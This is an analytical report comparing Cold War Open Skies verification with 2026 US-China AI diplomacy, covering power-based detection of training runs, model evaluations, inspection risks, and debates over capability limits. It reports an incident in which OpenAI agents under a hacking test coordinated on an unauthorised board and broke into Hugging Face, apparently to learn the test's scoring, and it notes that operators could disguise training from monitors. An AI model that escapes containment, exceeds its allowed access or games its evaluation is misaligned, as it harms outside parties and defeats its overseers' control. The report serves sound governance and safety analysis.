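An observer needs a measuring instrument on the premises to find out whether a site is training a model. In each step of training, the chips process data, calculate how the model should change, and update it. When thousands of chips train one model, they must stop to exchange results. The site's power use therefore rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Answering users' questions (inference) doesn't produce this regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

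In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could pick up this rhythm. The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and overheated or faulty equipment changes the pace, so they used a sonar technique that follows a tone as its pitch changes. With at least two meter readings a second, the technique detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, provided the operator was not trying to hide them. But all the data came from a computer model of a data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle also set off the detector.

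They allowed a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a data centre that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. Schelling's frightened radar crews had the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent when they judged a whole day's readings together, or one false alarm in about a thousand days. Across a hundred data centres, that would still mean an unfounded accusation about every ten days, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

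In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the dip in power during the update at the end of each step. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work on other types of chip.

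*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra equipment because it uses readings that chips already produce about themselves. Kimpson and colleagues put the accuracy of that method at 98.2 per cent. However, the operator's own software collects the readings, so a foreign government would have to trust the party it was checking. All three groups found that detection could become less reliable when an operator disguised the training.

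*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference could stop being a reliable boundary, because developers can increasingly improve a model's results by giving it more computation while it is in use, or by adapting it after the main training run. An inspector might correctly report that no large training run was under way and still miss a large gain in ability.

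A more ambitious approach is to account for everything the chips do. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this task in two. Inspectors would check that each declared use of the chips was what the operator claimed, and then that the declared uses added up to all the computing the chips had done. They would also have to look for undeclared chips.

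This resembles the problem of accounting for fissile material, which the negotiators of 1955 could not solve. If inspectors could measure Colossus 2's output to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), the uncertainty over 90 days would be about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly two-thirds of what Horinger could do in the same time. Inspectors could therefore confirm that most of a site's work was as declared, but small discrepancies would be hard to interpret.

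### What a model can do

Developers often do not know what a model can do until they test it, a point made in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop that OpenAI organised with the University of California, Berkeley. Even a complete account of a training run would therefore leave a rival guessing about the model's capabilities.

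An evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and scores its answers. Anyone can do this with a public product, but Baker and colleagues explain that this is not enough because it misses unreleased models, a tester cannot be certain of getting the same answers as other users, and the answers do not reveal the model's training history. An evaluator working inside the company could test unreleased models and compare a model with and without its safeguards to see whether it lacks an ability or the safeguards merely block it.

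Such an evaluator can much more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than show that it lacks one. If the model fails a test, the questions may have been poor, or another user may know how to get better results from it. Baker and colleagues treat the quality of the tests as a separate, unsolved problem. Inspectors could prove that a model scored below an agreed level without proving that it was safe.

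They would also need to know that the developer had given them the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal from locating chips and confirming that nobody is using known chips for a large training run. A state could achieve the other two goals without knowing what its rival's best model could do.

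### How people use it

Public use of a model is the easiest kind to observe, since a foreign government can open an account. A developer's internal use is much harder to observe. A company might have a model write software or run experiments for months before outsiders learn the model exists. Baker and colleagues list unsafe research, cyber attacks and disinformation among the large-scale uses that an inspection of public products would miss.

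To bill customers, companies already record how much each one uses a model. In principle, a government could compare those records with the computing a site had done. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found no company offering energy monitoring for individual requests, and rated the use of energy and cost data for governance as "speculative". It suggested that the method might become practical within two years if regulators pressed for it. Even good records would show only how much computing a customer bought, not what it was for. To learn that, someone would have to read users' questions, many of which are private. Billing records could also miss a company's internal use, which need not be billed.

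Incident reports can reveal something about internal use. Shoker and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies and governments share these reports and the results of safety tests, and that they use crisis hotlines. A report that a model had behaved dangerously during an experiment would give a rival information about both the model and the experiment. But reports come after the event and cover only what the developer noticed and chose to disclose. A company that reports nothing may have safe models, or it may not be looking hard for problems.

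An AI developer's employees usually know more about its work than outsiders can observe. Baker and colleagues think that protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff could start with relatively little preparation because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. They are probably the best method available today for monitoring inside a developer, but a government could make them almost worthless by punishing people who speak to foreigners.

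A trained model, like a hidden bomb, can't be found by searching a country. It is a file, and a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on a pocket-sized drive. In 1956 Dulles suggested watching the bombers because nobody could find the bombs. The equivalent for AI is to watch the chips, since a model needs thousands of them to serve millions of people or to run a large research programme. Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they concede that harmful use might be possible on a smaller scale.

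### What inspectors could give away

The most valuable secret in a data centre is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A Soviet photograph of a B-52 would have helped Moscow attack the aircraft, but not acquire one. In this respect AI inspection carries a larger risk than Open Skies did, and the risk grows as inspectors get closer to the chips.

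A rival who saw the training code and data could learn how to build a similar model more cheaply. The most informative inspection methods can expose this material, because chip logs and the traffic between chips can contain the model, the data and the code. Even power readings can reveal some information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of AI models and, in some cases, the text that users had typed.

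The danger probably depends on how detailed the readings are. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one chip ten million times a second, whereas Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole site. The slower readings should reveal far less about any particular model but can still help show whether training is under way. Gargiulo and Kulp also lost little accuracy when they thinned out their data by a factor of 256, so even their fast probe recorded more than was necessary. States could agree to take readings only as detailed as they need to detect training, much as the members of the 1992 treaty limited the resolution of their cameras.

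Inspection can also expose weaknesses in security. Plans of a site's power supply, cooling and computer network would help a saboteur. A rival might learn from a detailed incident report which attack got past a model's safeguards, and from a high score on a hacking test what it may have to defend against. Any device that inspectors install might contain hidden spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine it first. This is the same transparency-security trade-off, with the added risk that the observer might copy what it came to inspect.

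Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was fairly optimistic about these costs. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He concluded that secrecy concerns in AI could fall to a level that states have accepted before, if engineers first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. His comparison is convincing for the locations of data centres, many of which are already public. It is weaker for the chips themselves, because states let inspectors near nuclear weapons knowing that the inspectors could not leave with a copy.

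Some information is much less risky to share. Two governments could, for example, exchange safety tests without exchanging models. Shoker and colleagues note that research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable, which is why competing companies are often willing to publish their safety tests.

### Confirming one fact and hiding the rest

Privacy-preserving checks are meant to let an inspector confirm a fact about a model without seeing the model. Suppose two states agreed that no model might go into wide use until it had passed a particular safety test. Several of the methods that Baker and colleagues discuss could be combined roughly as follows:

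1. During training, the developer records fingerprints of the model. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
2. The developer declares what code and data it used, in encrypted form.
3. The inspectors choose parts of the training run at random. A small group of computers that both sides guard repeats those parts and checks that the results match the fingerprints.
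4. The same computers run the safety test and release only the result.
5. Once the model is in use, the inspectors compare its fingerprint with that of the model that passed.

Because the parts are chosen at random, inspectors need to repeat only a little of the work. If 1 per cent of the declared parts were false, a check of 300 parts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one part in ten thousand were false, the chance would be about 3 per cent. The method is much better at finding large violations than small ones. Chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors must also decide how large a difference to tolerate.

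The guarded computers would serve the role of the international control body that Eisenhower's plan lacked. The two governments would have to trust the computers instead of foreign officials.

China would rely partly on American-designed chips and the United States perhaps on Chinese ones, and either might fear a hidden function that leaked secrets or falsified results. Some of the necessary security features are already common in commercial chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that using them between rival states raises severe problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. An alternative is to attach separate devices that both sides have examined. Proposals of this kind include the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as still at an early design stage.

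Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every technical problem they identified, but they expected that states could get round the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers had made substantial progress. The power-monitoring experiments of 2026 are part of that progress, though one used simulated data and another tested only a single chip.

Unlike satellite observation, all of these checks need the consent of the state being inspected. For AI, the closest equivalent of the 1972 limits on missile silos would be a limit on the size of large data centres. States could verify compliance reasonably well now, at least at the sites they knew about, but the limit would restrict medical research and customer service as much as dangerous uses.

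## Whether AI diplomacy is turning from capability limits to mutual visibility

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to let each other inspect data centres or test unreleased models, and neither had publicly offered to limit its own models' abilities. Some American analysts think the talks should aim only to show each side how the other is handling the dangers. Others, including many of the people who build the most advanced models, want a limit on what models can do.

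### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Official talks then stopped for two years.

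In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on China, said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Next Web reported that the summit produced no schedule or signed text on AI.

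Officials held the first talks in September, on the weekend before Xi visited Washington. The talks were part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But the White House then published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

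On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after which Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported a further understanding that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

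Neither government is publicly known to have proposed a capability limit to the other. Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", in remarks that The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) prints in full. Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both leaders wanted regulations, but he apparently gave no details. The closest thing to an official proposal for limits was a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The military understanding restricts how armed forces may use AI but does not limit its capabilities.

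The governments therefore have not turned from limits to visibility, because they had no plans for limits to abandon. The United States did have disarmament plans in 1955, and it had to put them in doubt before it could pursue inspection instead. The incident channel is also very different from Open Skies, because each government will decide for itself what to report. It is closer to the American proposal of March 1956 that each side give notice of military movements.

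The United States does try to limit Chinese AI, but without China's agreement, through export controls on the chips that Chinese companies can buy. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, it tightened these controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

### The argument for limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, wants an international halt. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many in under twenty minutes. The treaty would also ban research that might produce dangerous systems with less computation. Inspectors would track chips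 and check how their owners used them.

MIRI argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so governments must stop before someone builds one. An inspector's report that a rival had already succeeded would come too late. The drafters concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked for something looser in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI development might speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and were especially worried about AI systems that build their successors. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter urged the American government to support international efforts to control the pace but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed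 the letter, and Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. So neither company made its promise of visibility conditional on a limit, but both wanted others to join before they slowed down in any lasting way.

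That condition resembles Eisenhower's demand for a foolproof system of inspection. It is easy to support a limit that takes effect only when every competitor accepts it. But the companies have gone somewhat further. Both paused training on new models after their systems broke into other organisations' computers, though they later restarted most of it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, does not expect a treaty soon. It wants the US and Chinese governments to define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from AI, so they know in advance what should make them slow down. It argues that they can do this without trusting each other, because each has its own reasons to fear losing control. An AI that caused nationwide chaos might threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing may think an American company is more likely than a Chinese one to release such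 a system.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants agreed constraints, which he expects to be modest for the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he favours even tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible. These positions are consistent, but a Chinese official who read both could reasonably question the purpose of the safety agreement.

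### Visibility without a bargain

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two would exchange information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, and each would learn what precautions the other was taking.

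Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none, and will then treat caution at home as a way of losing the race. He thinks American officials can learn a good deal from a technical conversation with their Chinese counterparts, because officials who have never thought seriously about a risk will find it hard to discuss in detail. He does not expect the Americans to believe Chinese promises, and he admits that such a conversation gives evidence of what the other side understands, not of what it will do.

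He also opposes loosening export controls on chips in exchange for safety precautions, because he thinks China would then carry out the precautions half-heartedly. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, agrees that the talks must stay separate from the economic contest. She wants each side to see enough of what the other fears, and of what it is doing about those fears, that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. The September talks did not follow her advice closely, since they took place alongside trade negotiations and the treasury secretary led the American side.

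MacCarthy and Schonander want still less from the talks. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models, keep them inside secure environments and prevent people from using them to make weapons. They adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action but advise against aiming even for shared norms. Agreed red lines might come later, once the parties had built a minimum of trust. They offer as a model the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither made his restraint depend on the other's.

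They keep their aims modest because a narrow technical agenda gives officials less to quarrel about than they had in 2024. But it leaves out the question that most worries the letter's signatories, which is whether the companies are going too fast for any of these precautions to work.

### Chinese fears of containment

Chinese leaders have said they take the risks of AI seriously. Thorbecke reports that in July Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington had cited national security to justify both its blacklists and its chip controls. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, warned that AI safety could become another way to contain China.

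The Center for American Progress describes a CCTV post, probably the same one, that set two conditions for discussion. The United States had to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. It also had to show that any rules would bind its own companies, by investigating them, opening them to outside audits and making their risk controls public. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media were also suspicious of the invitation to talk, attributing it to American fear of losing the race and expecting tighter controls to follow.

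The Center argues that the Americans have already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. Washington also held back some American models but did not restrict downloadable Chinese ones. But the Center notes that the administration keeps its system for reviewing new models secret. Beijing therefore cannot easily see some of the best evidence that Washington restrains its own companies.

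Mutual visibility would help with that complaint, but it would not change the chip controls, which Sheehan, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep out of the talks. From Beijing's point of view, the talks would mean discussing AI safety with a government that is trying to stop China from getting the best chips. Soviet leaders complained similarly about being asked to open their territory while American bases stayed where they were.

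### Limits that nobody can check

The 1955 argument for visibility rested on five premises: nobody could check the limits under discussion, the main danger was a rival's sudden move, visibility would calm both sides, it would not help the rival, and it would eventually lead to limits. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite Soviet-American work on satellite monitoring and inspection as a precedent for technical talks, but they do not make this argument about Open Skies. This report's judgments about how well each premise fits AI are therefore inferences from the two histories.

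Whether anyone can check an AI limit depends mostly on how low it is. Suppose a government wanted to break a limit secretly in 90 days with Nvidia H100 chips. On the simple assumptions used for Colossus 2, it would need roughly the following:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Chips needed | Power | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | Equipment that could fit in one large room |
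| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Less than a large hospital may use |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | About a quarter of the Horinger site |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | More than two and a half Horingers |

Analysts with satellite pictures have a reasonable chance of noticing a site that could break the highest of these limits. To enforce MIRI's limit, inspectors would have to find a few hundred chips, or about 80 if the cheater was willing to wait a year. That is much more like looking for hidden plutonium, which is why the draft treaty depends on tracking the chips themselves. Tracking would work best for chips that factories had not yet sold, because a government could have hidden some of the older ones before it signed.

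Defenders of limits can fairly reply that high limits on training computation can be checked. But a run below 10²⁷ operations may still produce a dangerous model, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, so a checkable limit could become too loose within a few years. Governments would then have to lower it, and each reduction would make it harder to check.

Bessent explained Washington's refusal by saying that China would not agree to a pause, not that nobody could verify one. The Center for American Progress suggests, optimistically, that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But Trump wants to preserve the American lead, just as officials in the 1950s wanted to preserve their nuclear advantage, and better inspection would not remove that objection.

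### The attack on Hugging Face

Open Skies addressed the danger that a rival might attack without warning. The nearest equivalent for AI is the danger that a rival might suddenly build a far more capable system and use it before anyone else could respond. Observing the rival's data centres might give useful warning of this. However, an incident in July 2026 suggests that the danger of a developer losing control of its own system is at least as urgent.

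Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. The agents, models that can take actions through software, were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

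An investigation published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had ordered the attack, and no other government was involved.

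Chinese observation of OpenAI probably would not have prevented this. Satellites could have shown the buildings, and power readings might have correctly shown that the chips were not training a model, but neither would have helped. A report of the agents' test scores could have revealed that they were good at hacking, but not that they had found a way out. OpenAI had far more information than any foreign inspector would have received, yet it did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended.

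The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would have had a better chance. Someone inside the company who was reading the agents' messages might have noticed thousands of them on an unauthorised board. But that person would have needed to be watching the right test and to have the power to stop it. The companies' promises, as ANI describes them, also concern independent evaluators, not foreign governments, so this kind of visibility may make a developer safer while its country's rivals learn little from it.

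Visibility between states could have mattered more if the agents had attacked a bank or power company in China. For several days Chinese officials would have faced an unexplained attack from American computers, and they might have taken it for a deliberate act by the American government. Schelling's argument about proving innocence applies well here, since Washington would have wanted Beijing to know that it had not ordered the attack and would have needed some way to show it.

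The new incident channel could carry that message only after OpenAI had discovered what happened and told Washington, so it could not have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Beijing might also have asked for proof. The most convincing proof would have been the agents' own records, which could reveal how OpenAI builds and tests its models. It would help if the two governments agreed before a crisis on what evidence each could safely hand over.

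Disclosing the attack afterwards had a clearer benefit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has wondered what would have happened if his company had kept quiet, and thinks AI needs a hundred times more transparency. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that honestly showing China what went wrong is a powerful way to influence it. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese ask questions. Such a briefing might help a Chinese company avoid the same mistake, which would also protect any American company its agents might otherwise have attacked.

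So the second premise is only partly true. A rival's sudden advance may still be a serious danger, and the July attack does not show otherwise. But for the kind of accident that has actually happened, the most useful observer is someone inside the developer, and foreign governments mainly need prompt, believable news of it.

### Whether visibility calms a rival

The U-2 photographs of Soviet bomber bases support Sheehan's view that ignorance makes governments assume the worst. But the photographs reassured Washington because they showed fewer bombers than it had feared. If the pilots had found hundreds, Washington would have built more of its own.

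Closer observation of AI companies might make the United States and China more suspicious of each other, even if the information each gets is accurate. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any of their models over the past year, Thorbecke reports. An American official could take this as proof that China was skimping on safety. A Chinese official could draw the same conclusion about the United States from 700 agents attacking a company.

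Some of the evidence is encouraging. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese researchers ignore the dangers. Sheehan would add that officials who know of a specific weakness can discuss how to fix it, which they can't do with only a general suspicion.

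But even very good news might not slow the race. Schelling's two governments would fight only out of fear, whereas a government that wants to lead in AI may still want to lead after learning that its rival is careful. American companies are also racing one another, and Thorbecke thinks this competition puts the most pressure on them. Better information about China would take away an excuse for racing, but it would not relieve that pressure.

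### Espionage again

Some former American officials defend the talks as a source of valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). These Americans were presumably trying to persuade sceptics at home, but Chinese officials can read the same article and could object to the talks as espionage, as Khrushchev did to Open Skies.

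The supporters of dialogue know about the problem and propose limiting what each side reveals. Singer thinks the two countries can discuss how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share the specialised biological knowledge they put into models, or explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He would want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

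This rule is sensible, but people usually can't measure the two percentages beforehand. Sheehan acknowledges that learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning to build it. The Center for American Progress goes further and argues that methods for controlling AI give no long-term competitive advantage, so both countries should publish them, and the United States should sometimes do so even if China does not. The argument is convincing about accidents, which harm people on both sides. It is less convincing about competition, because a company that can reliably control a powerful model can also sell it to more cautious customers.

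The imbalance in visibility between the two countries may also be the reverse of what it was in 1955. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, point out that anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and a US government centre already tests some of them. The most advanced American models are closed, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its model Mythos.

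If the United States and China let each other test their best models, the United States would probably give up more secrets, because Americans can already download and examine much of what Chinese companies make. Chinese companies may keep their strongest models private before release, however, so downloads do not show everything. If the two countries opened their data centres to each other, China would probably give up more. This suggests an exchange in which China revealed more about its data centres and chips and the United States more about its models. No government has publicly proposed this, and American companies would have strong commercial reasons to object.

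### From visibility to limits

Eisenhower said that inspection would make disarmament easier to reach. Advocates of visibility in AI make a similar claim more cautiously. Loke and Casper think technical meetings about open-weight models could prepare the way for agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider such lines only after gradual confidence-building. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and accepts that his approach might not be enough.

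The nuclear record gives them limited support, since 16 years passed between the first U-2 flights and the first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. If AI develops as fast as the letter's signatories fear, such a delay would be far too long. China may also refuse a limit while American companies are ahead, just as Moscow would not accept a settlement that left it behind.

A supporter of visibility could answer that governments already know how to watch chips and data centres and need only decide to do it. That would save some of the time, but it would not settle when to stop. The most useful proposal on that question comes from the Center for American Progress, which suggests that the two countries define in advance what sort of event or ability should make them slow down. Each observation could then have a consequence. Moscow asked for roughly this in 1955, when it wanted the steps after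 the flights put in writing.

The two governments announced no such definition in September or November. Without one, an incident report may lead to a limit, an expression of sympathy or no response.

### Whether Khrushchev's complaint applies

Khrushchev objected that the flights would let the arms build-up continue. Under AI safety in parallel, both countries would likewise go on developing more powerful models while they compared precautions, and Sheehan does not hide this. The Soviet phrase "control without disarmament" would describe his proposal fairly well.

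In 1955 the complaint came from the weaker power, which wanted the stronger one to reduce its arsenal. China is behind in the most advanced AI, but in its public statements in 2026 it has emphasized the danger of restrictions more than the speed of American development. The people who now complain that AI development continues are mostly outside government, and many work for the companies developing it.

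The objection is also stronger for AI than it was for bombers. A bomber parked on a runway harms nobody, so a continued build-up could be fairly safe if neither side had a reason to attack first. Schelling showed that larger forces might even make an attack less tempting. An AI system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the agents did in July, without anyone deciding to use it. More capable systems could do more harm in such an accident. Watching the whole process would let a rival see this danger grow but would not reduce it.

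A limit would not necessarily have prevented the July attack either. OpenAI had already trained the agents, so a cap on future training would have come too late, and the immediate failure was in how the company contained them. Better containment methods might have helped, and MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange these, among other things. Their modest proposal therefore fits this accident better than a satellite or a treaty on future models. It offers much less protection against a system so capable that its developers do not know how to contain it, which is the case MIRI and the letter's signatories have in mind.
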